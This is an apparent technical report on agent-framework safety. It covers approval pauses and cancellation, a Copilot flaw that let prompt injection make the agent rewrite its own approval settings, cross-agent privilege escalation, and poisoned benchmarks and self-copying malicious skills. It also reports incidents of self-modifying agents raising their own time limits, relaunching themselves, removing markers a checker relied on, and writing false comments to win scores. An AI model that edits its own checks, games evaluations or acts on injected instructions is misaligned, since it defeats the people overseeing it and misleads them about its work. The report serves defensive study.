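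A framework that runs branches in parallel and suspends only the branch that asked for approval has three options. It can make every other outside action wait until someone answers, which loses some of the speed of running in parallel. It can let some of those actions run during the pause. Or it can add a component, separate from the normal scheduling, that decides whether to allow each action before it happens. This component could be part of the framework or a program outside it.

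### Re-execution on resume

A single LangGraph function might pay a deposit and then pause for the manager to approve the balance. When the manager approves, LangGraph runs the function again from the start, and the supplier receives the deposit twice.

LangChain documents this behaviour and advises developers to put outside actions after the approval request, move them into a separate function, or make them idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. A payment request can be idempotent if it carries a reference that lets the payment provider recognise a repeat.

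Some developers find the advice awkward to follow. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer asked for a supported way to detect that a function is resuming. Without one, the developer would have to split each such function in two, which felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer had found an internal flag that changes when a function resumes, but it also changes when LangGraph retries a function after an error.

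LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK all avoided the repeat by saving completed work and reusing it. The double payment therefore results from LangGraph's design, which both of its editions share.

### Worker threads that nobody can interrupt

Python can cancel async code at the points where it waits, for example for a reply from a server, but it can't stop ordinary code running on a worker thread. If a user cancels a run while a thread is working, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, but the thread keeps running and completes its action, such as paying an invoice. In LangGraph.js, even async code kept running after cancellation, because JavaScript can't interrupt a promise, its standard object for a result that will arrive later.

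Whether cancellation works can therefore depend on how somebody wrote the payment tool, which the person pressing the button has no way of seeing.

Timeouts fail for the same reason. Pydantic's *Timeouts*, a documentation page for a framework outside the study, says that a synchronous tool that exceeds its limit "is not actually stopped" and that its thread runs to completion. The model receives a message that the tool timed out and may call it again, so a payment tool could make the same payment twice.

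Frameworks differ in how they handle timeouts and cancellation while tools are running. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow timeouts on synchronous tools, and OpenAI's *Tools* page limits the feature to async ones. CrewAI waits for the late work to finish before it reports the timeout. This makes the report too late to be useful as a deadline, but the work is no longer running when the caller receives it. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a choice between cancelling immediately, after the model's current reply, or after the current tool calls finish. For payments, waiting for the tools is usually safer because the user then knows what happened.

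A stop also has to leave the model with an accurate account of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a stop that closed an open approval request. The model was told that the request had been denied and that it should not retry, although nobody had refused anything. The paper lists truthful reporting as an open problem. Its tests cover more basic requirements, such as starting no new tool or model request after accepting a stop, but one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and the cause remains unknown.

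### How often models request actions together

The parallel failure can occur only when a model requests a consequential action alongside another action. SoundGate's developer measured how often models do this, using ten invented tasks that each offered one consequential tool and two harmless lookups. Each model ran each task 100 times. GPT-4o combined the consequential call with a lookup in 14% of the runs in which it made that call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. Results for the other models depended on the service that ran them. With more direct access, the rate was 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

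A second experiment connected live models to LangGraph and used the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. LangGraph ran the consequential action during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. It did so every time a model requested the actions together.

The experiment confirms, with real models making the requests, that LangGraph doesn't freeze parallel work. It doesn't show a payment getting past its own check, because the test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, leaving no approval request directly before the action. For that reason, and because the tasks were the worst ones available, the result doesn't mean that approval fails 18% of the time.

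On more realistic tasks, models usually made changes one at a time. The developer recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark covering retail and airlines. The models often looked up several things at once and then acted in sequence. None of the 71 turns with a consequential action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o made two or more changes at once in nine of its 52 turns with a consequential action, while Claude never did.

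The models tend to behave this way, but nothing in the framework enforces it. When the task called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks require at least two changes. Prompt injection can also induce a model to request actions together, so the models' usual behavior offers little protection against an attacker.

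In public bug trackers, SoundGate's developer found 13 direct reports of related failures in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Users described runs that restarted from the beginning and work that continued after it was cancelled. Five reports concerned approvals in parallel branches, but none described an action taking effect while a person was still deciding. Users may not notice such cases, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

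### How SoundGate decides on an action

SoundGate runs as a separate program. Before a tool does anything to the outside world, a wrapper around it requests permission from SoundGate, and the tool proceeds only if SoundGate releases the action. The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python and requires no change to the framework.

Each request identifies the run and the action, for example "pay invoice 812", and specifies whether the action needs approval. SoundGate first checks whether someone has cancelled the run, and refuses the request if so. Next, it refuses the action if it has already released it in that run or if a person has rejected it. If the action needs approval and has none, SoundGate holds it. Otherwise it releases the action.

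These rules cover the earlier examples. When LangGraph reruns the function that pays the deposit, SoundGate blocks the duplicate payment. It also blocks any payment attempted by a worker thread that is still running after a cancellation. If SoundGate is unavailable, the tool must not proceed.

The application's developer has to use the same identifier each time a payment is repeated, so that SoundGate can recognise the repeat, and a different identifier for each different payment. If two different payments share an identifier, SoundGate will block the second as a duplicate. That mistake will at least be noticed, because the supplier will complain about the unpaid invoice.

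SoundGate adds less to approval pauses than the headline result suggests. In the live-model experiment, it reduced the 215 failures to zero in 1,200 runs, but it did so by requiring approval for the consequential action itself. It doesn't freeze the other branches, so if the invoice agent's developer marked only the payment as needing approval, SoundGate would still release the email at once. A developer can get much the same protection by placing the framework's own approval check on every consequential action. SoundGate's protection against repeated and late actions is a more substantial gain.

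SoundGate also can't recall an action it has released. If the user cancels after the payment request has been sent, the money may still move. Some payments have separate steps, such as reserving the money and then collecting it, and each step needs its own request to SoundGate.

Temporal is an engine that records the completed steps of a long-running job so that the job can survive a crash. This different approach solves part of the problem. In the same tests, Temporal didn't repeat completed work on resuming. But a parallel action still ran during an approval pause, a task that didn't regularly check in kept running after cancellation, and an action took effect after a timeout.

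### The condition that every action must pass through the gate

SoundGate's guarantees hold only if every tool call passes through its permission code (complete mediation). If a developer forgets to wrap a tool in that code, the tool runs unchecked and nothing reveals the omission. A supplied program searches for unwrapped tools but can miss indirect calls.

A stricter option is to have Linux block all of a tool's network connections except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then returns an error instead of making a payment. In the tests, all five Python frameworks worked with SoundGate under this restriction. Actions that go through shared files or other programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

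A tool that can contact only SoundGate can't contact the payment provider, even after the manager approves. The tests used harmless stand-ins for outside actions, so this problem didn't arise. A real system would presumably need another component to enforce SoundGate's decision and send the approved payments.

### Proofs, tests and overhead

SoundGate's developer used formal verification to prove mathematically that, in a simplified model of SoundGate's decision rules, a rejected action never goes ahead, no action goes ahead twice, a cancelled run releases nothing more, and an action that needs approval waits for it. One tool proved these properties for requests handled one at a time. Another checked every possible order of events in small cases, the largest with about 75 million distinct states. A third extended the core safety result to any number of runs and actions.

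The proofs don't cover the whole running program, so the developer also compared the program with the model over 12 million random operations and found no difference. Another tool examined every possible ordering of two competing threads in three small tests. During development, automated checks had found two faults, one of which could have released an action twice.

The proofs don't cover the network connection, the disk, Rust's standard library, the optional version that runs on several machines, or the code around each tool. A company adopting SoundGate should worry most about the code around each tool, because even a perfect decision rule has no effect on a tool whose code never calls it.

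In testing, SoundGate blocked every failure the study had found, on all six frameworks, for actions that passed through it. It also let legitimate work proceed, releasing all 20 changes that GPT-4o requested on 20 τ-bench retail tasks. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change to tasks that took 30 to 40 seconds. The agent did worse on five tasks and better on three than in the run without SoundGate. Random variation probably explains the difference, since SoundGate refused nothing, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out that it slightly lowers the agent's success rate.

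SoundGate can record each decision on disk before answering, so that the decision survives a crash. This raises the typical delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. With 128 clients at once, SoundGate still handled about 12,000 requests per second in this mode. The delay is trivial compared with the several minutes a manager might take to approve an invoice.

### Whether vendors promised a full stop

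Vendors can reply that they never promised to freeze everything, and their documentation partly supports them. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript says that a call needing approval doesn't execute and that the run pauses at the end of the turn. *Interrupts*, from the documentation for Strands Agents, a framework outside the study, warns that other tools running at the same time will still execute unless they are interrupted too.

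A reader of other passages could fairly conclude that nothing else happens during a pause. LangChain describes an interrupt as a way to "pause graph execution", and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python, the edition in the study, says that execution pauses when a tool needs approval.

SoundGate's developer answers that the problem is a mismatch between what these controls appear to guarantee and what they do, and leaves it to the maintainers to judge which cases are bugs. The argument requires only that an action needing approval wait for it, not that parallel branches block one another in general. The developer also points out that frameworks differ, so at least some failures are avoidable.

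The vendors have the better case on approval pauses. LangGraph met the study's own requirement when the approval request came directly before the action, and OpenAI documents the same behaviour for its SDK. Clearer warnings about parallel actions would still help. The criticism of cancellation and timeouts is much stronger. A framework shouldn't report that work has stopped if a payment may still go through, whatever its documentation says.

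## Coding agents that could write their own settings

An approval pause is of little use if the agent can turn it off. In August 2025, Microsoft published a fix for CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The flaw let Copilot edit a project file without the user's approval, even though that file contained a setting that controlled whether Copilot had to ask for approval. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could use the flaw to take control of a developer's computer.

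### The August fix and the September protection

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft replied some weeks later that it was already tracking it. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record, gives the flaw a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and credits two other finders, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk. Microsoft knew of no attacks and considered them fairly unlikely.

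The record lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, with version 17.14.12 as the fix, but Rehberger demonstrated the attack in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a separate editor. He says that the August updates solved the problem, but a broader protection reached VS Code only on 11 September, according to Microsoft's release notes, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). Since then, the agent has had to ask before editing common system folders, anything outside the project, and files whose names start with a dot, which usually hold configuration.

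Microsoft also renamed the setting that turns off all confirmations and deliberately did not carry over users' old choices. Anyone who wanted it had to turn it on again, after a warning described in the notes as "deservedly scary-looking". Some users had enabled it because they wrongly thought another feature required it.

### Gaps in the new check

The September check soon needed repairs. GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), an advisory from 11 November, explains that the check had covered changes to existing files but not the creation of new ones, so a project without a settings file was unprotected. A second advisory with the same title describes a repair that validates the paths passed to the editing tools. Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62449* probably concerns the same fault, since it records a path error that could bypass the same protection. *CVE-2025-62453* records another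 bypass, which Microsoft attributes to poor validation of the model's output.

Nine days later, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-64660, with a severity of 8.0, slightly above the original flaw's. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) mentions only improper access control and a fix in VS Code 1.106.2. In a post collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, Marzuk wrote that he had bypassed the August fix and that the new fix addressed his bypass. The Hacker News (2025) lists CVE-2025-64660 among flaws in which a prompt injection edits workspace configuration files, where VS Code also keeps settings.

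*Microsoft Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (stack.watch, 2026) lists another path error, from June 2026, but does not name the bypassed security feature. Like Cursor's path rules, Microsoft's check missed some cases, which Microsoft has had to add one at a time.

The Hacker News lists flaws similar to Copilot's in Cursor, Roo Code and Zed, and says that Anthropic dealt with the problem in Claude Code by adding a security warning.

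### Why project files carry authority

Teams keep settings in the project folder so that everyone who downloads the code gets the same formatter, test commands and tool servers. The agent's job is to change files in that folder. The editor applies a settings file because of its location, regardless of whether a developer, a stranger or an agent wrote a particular line. Letting the agent work on the project therefore also let it change its own rules.

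Saving edits before users had reviewed them made this worse. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that VS Code showed users each edit with buttons to keep or undo it, but had already saved the edit to disk, so the "keep" button did nothing. VS Code also reloads its settings after every change, so in a test by GitHub's researcher, an altered tool-server entry started a program before the researcher could respond. VS Code saved edits immediately by design, because the agent works through several files step by step. This is sensible for source code, which usually does nothing until somebody runs it, but bad for settings, which take effect as soon as they are saved.

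VS Code asks users whether they trust a project. If they decline, it opens the project in restricted mode, which disables Copilot's chat and stops tasks from running automatically. But Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* says that tool-server lists in the project inherit this trust, and it advises users to review changes that others make to them. Trusting a project may therefore also mean trusting entries that someone adds to these lists later.

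Opening every project in restricted mode would be safer, but a VS Code team member quoted by Visual Studio Magazine (2026) doubted this would ever happen, because it would confuse users and change the product too much. The team planned a narrower change to the default for tasks.

An agent may be able to write other kinds of files besides its settings. The main kinds work roughly as follows, though the details vary between products.

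| What the agent may write | When the software reads it | What authority it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | At startup and, in VS Code, after every change | Can turn off approval requests or choose which programs the editor runs |
| Tool-server lists | When a server starts, which a change to the list can trigger | Start programs under the user's account |
| Startup hooks | At fixed moments, such as the start of a session | Run commands without any decision by the model |
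| Instruction files | At the start of a session or with each request | Guide the model as standing instructions |
| Memory | At the start of a session or when the agent looks something up | Guides the model in later sessions |
| Skills | Descriptions at startup, full instructions when the model judges them relevant | Guide the model and may supply scripts for it to run |

Ordinary program code acts on settings, tool-server lists and hooks, so a hostile entry works every time. Written instructions are less certain to work because the model may refuse to follow them, as the OpenClaw agent Ash sometimes did with its "constitution". A developer who can protect only some of these files should start with the ones that program code acts on.

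Hooks deserve particular care because they can also be a defence. GitHub (2026) promotes them as a way to enforce policies and block commands before they run, so an agent that can edit its hooks could remove those checks.

### Agents that can change each other's settings

In September 2025, Rehberger described a way around protections that cover only an agent's own files. Many developers run several coding agents, such as Copilot and Claude Code, on one computer. A prompt injection could make one agent loosen the other's restrictions, and the second agent could then do the same for the first. Simon Willison (2025) notes in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that well-designed agents had by then locked down their own settings, but that running several agents together brings the vulnerability back.

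If Copilot's list of protected files contains only its own settings, Copilot treats Claude Code's settings like any other text in the project. The operating system normally doesn't separate the two agents' files either, because both agents run under the same user's account. Each vendor would have to protect every other vendor's files, including those of products released later.

VS Code's rule about names that start with a dot covers more agent settings than a list of VS Code's own files would, because many agents keep their configuration in hidden folders. But the names of the common instruction files AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md don't start with a dot, so the rule doesn't cover them. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* shows that VS Code reads both by default. If Claude Code follows an injected instruction and edits CLAUDE.md, the new text can influence Copilot as well.

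Microsoft did cut one connection between agents in VS Code 1.104, which by default no longer finds or uses tool servers that the user has set up in other applications.

In response, Willison resolved to run agents in a locked-down container. This protects each agent's personal settings if every agent has its own container. It gives less protection to settings in the project folder, because two agents working on the same project usually need to share that folder.

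### Changes that outlast the session

Ending a session doesn't undo what the agent wrote during it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for downloaded skills, which often include scripts as well as instructions, in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. They first published the analysis in April 2026 and have since added later incidents.

A user approves a skill once, when installing it. Li and colleagues point out that this approval carries over to every later session and covers anything the agent can do, not just what the skill's description mentions. The approval is also tied to the skill's identity rather than its current content, so a tampered version inherits it.

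Suppose a developer installs a skill for converting images, and its instructions make the agent add one line to AGENTS.md and another to the agent's permission settings. If the developer later becomes suspicious and deletes the skill, both lines remain, and the agent reads them the next time it starts. It has no way to tell them from lines the developer wrote. To clean up, the developer has to check every file in the table above, which few people would think to do.

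The argument follows directly from how these files work, but there is little evidence of real cases. None of the seven incidents that Li and colleagues analyse shows a skill changing an agent's settings. Their examples of hostile configuration are two flaws in Claude Code that Check Point Research found, and in both, the settings arrived with a repository. CVE-2025-59536 (severity 8.7) let a repository's hooks run commands before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the project. CVE-2026-21852 (severity 5.3) let a project setting redirect the user's traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker's server. Anthropic has fixed both flaws, but they show how much authority a project's settings can carry, whoever wrote them.

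### Four ways to protect the settings

One fix is to keep policy outside the project. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* tells Copilot users to put their approval rules for terminal commands in their personal settings, not the project's. An older mode still applies project rules, but Microsoft will remove it in February 2027. This is inconvenient for teams that want to distribute a list of approved test commands with their code, because each developer now has to add the rules by hand. The rules also don't apply when the agent runs on a remote machine.

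Moving the rules outside the project helps only if the agent can't write to the new location. GitHub's researcher got Copilot to alter a personal settings file that was outside the project.

A read-only mount enforces that limit in the sandbox by letting programs read a file or folder but not change it. Unlike a check on the agent's editing tools, it also covers shell commands. Li and colleagues recommend read-only mounts for configuration files, with a confirmation step when the user wants a change, and expect the extra prompts to affect only a few skills.

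They also say it would prevent attacks like CVE-2025-59536, which seems too optimistic. The hostile hooks in that case came with the repository, so nobody had to write to a protected file. A mount can also miss files that don't exist yet. Claude Code's Linux sandbox made existing settings files read-only but didn't stop a new one from being created in a project that had none (CVE-2026-25725), which was much the same oversight as Copilot's.

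With a read-only mount, users can't have the agent add a formatter or a tool server to the project. Git may also fail when it switches to a branch with a different version of the protected file. The approach suits ordinary coding agents much better than agents designed to rewrite their own code.

Companies can let an administrator manage settings through policies. Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* says that a policy value overrides the default, the user's choice and the project's. An agent without administrator rights therefore can't override a policy by editing a project file. Administrators can control automatic approval, the sandbox and access to tool servers this way, but the settings reference does not mark the list of files that need confirmation as a setting they can manage.

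This is the most restrictive fix for anyone who wants project-level settings, because only the administrator can loosen a rule, even when a project has a good reason for it. It also works poorly across products. Claude and Codex sessions in VS Code can't enforce the controls a company sets for Copilot, so VS Code disables those sessions where such controls apply, unless the administrator makes an exception.

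Requiring confirmation before an agent changes protected paths interferes least with project settings, since the agent can still change them if the user agrees. In *Harden tool authorization*, Feldman describes a change to the code editor Zed that requires confirmation whenever a file tool would edit, copy, move or delete settings, even if the user has chosen to allow everything by default. The change also recognises settings paths in folders that don't exist yet.

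Deciding how much to protect is difficult. Snowflake's *Permission modes* has a longer list that includes Git's own files, lists of software packages and build files. Changes to any of these can lead to code running, but developers change package lists often, so protecting them would mean more approval requests, and Claude Code's users paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Microsoft also warns that its check doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it.

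A compromise would be to let project files tighten the rules but never loosen them. A team could still require approval for a risky deployment script, while an agent that edited the file could only restrict itself further. Teams would need another way to share a list of approved commands.

### What coding agents do by default

By default, Copilot now asks the user to confirm any action not already allowed by a rule, a saved approval or an earlier check by the software. Its command sandbox is off by default and, according to the settings reference, available only on macOS and Linux. New users who keep the default settings therefore rely mainly on confirmation requests to protect configuration files.

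By default in VS Code, Claude asks before editing files. This covers settings without a list of protected names, but it also produces the most requests, and users can switch to a mode that edits automatically. Codex, by default, can edit project files and run routine commands inside a sandbox without asking, and the user reviews requests for access beyond that. The companies' own applications may have different defaults.

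Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, approves file edits automatically by default and asks before running shell commands. This is convenient for everyday programming but safe only if edits to settings files are handled separately.

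## Agents built to rewrite their own code and skills

Some agents are built to change themselves, unlike Copilot, whose developers never meant it to change its own approval settings. These agents usually work in a cycle in which the agent proposes and makes a change to its own code, then takes a benchmark. The surrounding software keeps versions that do well and starts again from one of them. The score replaces a person's judgement about whether the change was good, so the cycle is only as trustworthy as the score.

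### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The system tests this child on ten coding tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well. The child joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores poorly.

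The chance of becoming a parent depends on the share of tasks an agent solves, *α*, and the number of working children it already has, *n*. Its weight in the draw is

1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a selection weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. One that solves 20% and has no children gets about 0.05, so the system can still pick it but rarely does. Keeping weaker agents eligible proved useful, because the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents. A variant that kept only the latest working version ended at 23% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The full system went from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. Its improvements included a more precise editing tool and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

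The agent may change any of its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the underlying model, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Everything runs in a sandbox, with a strict time limit on each run. The prompt for proposing improvements also forbids endless loops in the agent's code, but only the time limit would stop one. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can also rewrite the part that proposes changes. Its evaluator, task data, model and number of rounds stay fixed, partly to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation.

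### Two early incidents

Sakana AI's AI Scientist ran machine-learning experiments, wrote papers about them and could edit the experiment code. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in one run, the system added a command to launch its own program again, and the number of processes grew until a person intervened. In some other runs, its experiments exceeded the time limit, and it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The paper acknowledges that the system had minimal sandboxing and recommends containers, restricted internet access and storage limits.

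The researchers observed only the edits and their effects, and the edits don't require a wish to keep running or escape control. The system's job was to complete experiments, and raising the time limit is the shortest way to get past a timeout. The same tendency to edit code around obstacles was sometimes helpful. The researchers had forgotten to create a folder for results, and in every run that produced a paper, the system had found and fixed the mistake. Both the missing folder and the short time limit were easy to fix in the code, and the software marked neither as off limits.

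The Darwin Gödel Machine incident came from a side experiment. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up tool calls and their results, including passing tests. Zhang and colleagues tasked the system with fixing this. The agent's code recorded special markers whenever it used a real tool. A hidden checker searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model had imitated a tool call.

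One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with real improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications without solving the problem. It removed the markers the checker looked for, despite an instruction not to change them.

Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, meaning that the agent met the measurable target without doing the task. The term fits the result, but the cause is less clear. A comment in the changed code gives the purpose as using a "structured format instead of text markers", and a programmer could plausibly make the same edit for that reason. The model may have been trying to defeat the check, or it may have broken the check by accident while tidying the code, and the system would have rewarded it in either case.

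Descriptions of such cases often use words that imply the model intended to deceive. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that claimed skills the code didn't use, and the labelling model repeated the claims. Dharna and colleagues call this "lying", but they observed only that the comments were false and the scoring favoured them. Showing the labelling model only the code fixes the problem whether or not the first model intended to deceive. Intent would matter more for predicting what the model does next, because a model that understood the check might look for another way around it.

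### Why the evidence has to come from outside

If an agent can edit its evaluator, its score may rise because the agent improved or because it made the test easier, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. A time limit in code the agent can edit has the same weakness, since a run may finish within the limit only because the agent raised it. If the agent can edit its log, an entry may be missing because nothing happened or because the agent stopped recording events.

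Putting the evaluator where the agent can't edit it isn't always enough. In the marker experiment, the checker was hidden and the agent couldn't edit it, but the agent could edit the code that wrote the markers the checker relied on. A sound design would have used a program outside the agent to run the tools and record each call.

A series of small changes can also remove human control over an agent. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval that governed the tool. They call this progressive envelope degradation, and no single step necessarily shows the full loss of control. A reviewer who sees only the latest change would miss it, so the record of changes has to cover the whole sequence and be stored where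 the agent can't alter it.

### Three agents and a poisoned benchmark

Bad tasks can teach an agent bad habits even when the evaluator is well protected. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), Roesner and Kohno asked whether an attacker who controls only the benchmark can make an agent's later versions write insecure code on ordinary tasks. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Thompson's compiler put a hidden flaw back into itself even when someone rebuilt it from clean source code.

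Roesner and Kohno tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). In these tests, SICA changed mainly by rewriting its own instructions. The main benchmark rewarded programs that didn't check a website's certificate, which proves the site's identity. Such programs seem to work normally, but anyone who can intercept the connection can impersonate the site. After several rounds on this benchmark, each agent solved ten neutral tasks, three times each.

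| System | Model | Insecure solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs |

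Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no insecure solutions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's original prompt asks for general improvements and discourages ones tailored to a particular task. In early tests, the system never produced the kind of code-writing tool the attack needed, so Roesner and Kohno rewrote the prompt to encourage such tools. An attacker in their scenario couldn't change the prompt, so their results don't show that the original system is vulnerable.

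SICA needed only a newer model, but Hyperagents needed a repair to its test setup. The evaluator was outside the editable area, but the setup had left the hidden tests and model answers in the project's version history, where Sonnet 4.5 found them in early runs.

Many other attempts failed. Roesner and Kohno first tried five kinds of flaw. They dropped three early, and a fourth, a hidden backdoor, worked only once. With gpt-oss-120b, the altered Darwin Gödel Machine built an unsafe tool in one run but never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, it wrote tools that kept the certificate check on by default. Roesner and Kohno drew on these lessons to choose two more flaws, which partly succeeded. One led the three systems to skip a check on signed data in 15 to 43 of 48 neutral solutions.

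The certificate habit was hard to remove once an agent had picked it up. Roesner and Kohno kept evolving one contaminated agent from each system on other benchmarks. After the clean benchmark, the agents still wrote 28 to 30 insecure solutions out of 30. A general security benchmark with a certificate task added barely helped. Only a benchmark designed against this flaw lowered the count substantially, to 8 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and zero for the other two. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction completely. This is discouraging because a defender usually won't know which flaw to design against.

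Roesner and Kohno attribute resistance to the attack partly to the Darwin Gödel Machine's preference for general improvements, which its developers had not intended as a security measure. They can't be sure of the cause, since the systems also ran on different models. The attack worked best when the flaw was a familiar piece of code, caused no visible trouble on ordinary tasks and was necessary to pass the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving the agent explicit security guidance and using a trusted internal benchmark alongside any outside one.

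Review by other models was unreliable. SICA's committee of three model reviewers approved the bad instructions. When Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer, it first accepted skipping the check on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail the benchmark. In the next round it required the check, and the resulting solutions were safe. A reviewer that made veto decisions without considering the benchmark score would be more dependable.

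An ordinary code scanner should also catch a flaw this blatant. Every task in the poisoned benchmark encouraged the same flaw, so it is unknown whether a few bad tasks hidden among hundreds of good ones would have the same effect.

### Skill libraries that an agent writes for itself

An agent can also change its future behaviour by saving small programs, called skills, for later use. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, introduced this design. For each new task, it searches its library for skills with similar descriptions, then reuses one or writes and stores a new one. Voyager's skills are executable code, unlike the instruction files that OpenClaw calls skills.

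*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) shows how one malicious skill can multiply without being run. The agent reads the skill as an example, imitates it and saves a new skill that contains the same harmful code. Wu and colleagues call this self-poisoning.

Wu and colleagues planted eight malicious skills in a library with 232 harmless ones and gave agents 153 programming tasks. The harmful code was a stand-in that sent fake credentials to a server on the same machine, inside a wrapper that made it look like a required part of every skill. Depending on the model, the agent wrote and stored an infected skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, and nearly all the copies ran. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as they started with. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks even without the wrapper.

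The setup favoured the attack, because the agent had to write a reusable tool for every task and the researchers had selected tasks that suited such tools. DeepSeek's rate fell from 41.8% to 25.8% when the test covered all 500 tasks in the benchmark. The study's highest figure, 86.7%, comes from 15 tasks that closely matched the planted skills' descriptions. The control, which supposedly contained neither the wrapper nor the harmful code, scored 46.7% on the same tasks, so the measure must also count some harmless copying. The difference of 40 percentage points between the two scores is a better guide to the attack's effect.

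Deleting the planted skills did not always end the infection. In another test, Wu and colleagues removed them after the first round and replaced half the library each round, mostly with skills the agent had written. After five rounds, Qwen3-Coder-Next was still writing infected skills in 68% of tasks. Three of the six models stayed infected, while DeepSeek and MiniMax returned to normal at once.

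Wu and colleagues explain the difference with a formula from the study of epidemics:

*ρ* = *c* × *q* × *φ*

Here *q* is the number of times per round that the agent retrieves an infected skill, *c* is the chance that it copies the skill after retrieving it, and *φ* is the share of new copies that survive into the next library. If the agent retrieves the skill four times, copies it half the time and keeps half the copies, *ρ* is 1 and the infection replaces itself. The infection tends to grow if *ρ* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. DeepSeek copied infected skills more readily than any other model, but its new skills were too specialised for the agent to retrieve in later tasks. The formula explains infections better than it forecasts them, because with values measured in advance it wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would last.

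Existing detectors did badly on the skills that agents wrote. A blocklist of the planted skills' names caught none, because the agent chooses new names. A code scanner caught 85%, but only 7% after a one-line change to the harmful code. A classifier that looks for injected instructions caught 11% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged 43% of the clean ones.

Adding four lines to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to distrust and not reproduce text in retrieved skills that calls for copying, worked much better. Infection fell to 1.8% or less in the main tests and to at most 6.7% in any test, with no significant loss in completed tasks. This takes little effort and is well worth doing, but it still depends on the model following the instructions.

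Wu and colleagues also propose a stricter defence outside the model. New skills go into quarantine, where later tasks can't retrieve them until a curator approves and signs them. They prove that this stops the spread from one agent-written skill to the next, as long as the agent can't forge a signature. Quarantine doesn't stop the first copy from running, and the agent can't build on its new skills until someone has reviewed them.

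### Keeping self-modification reviewed and reversible

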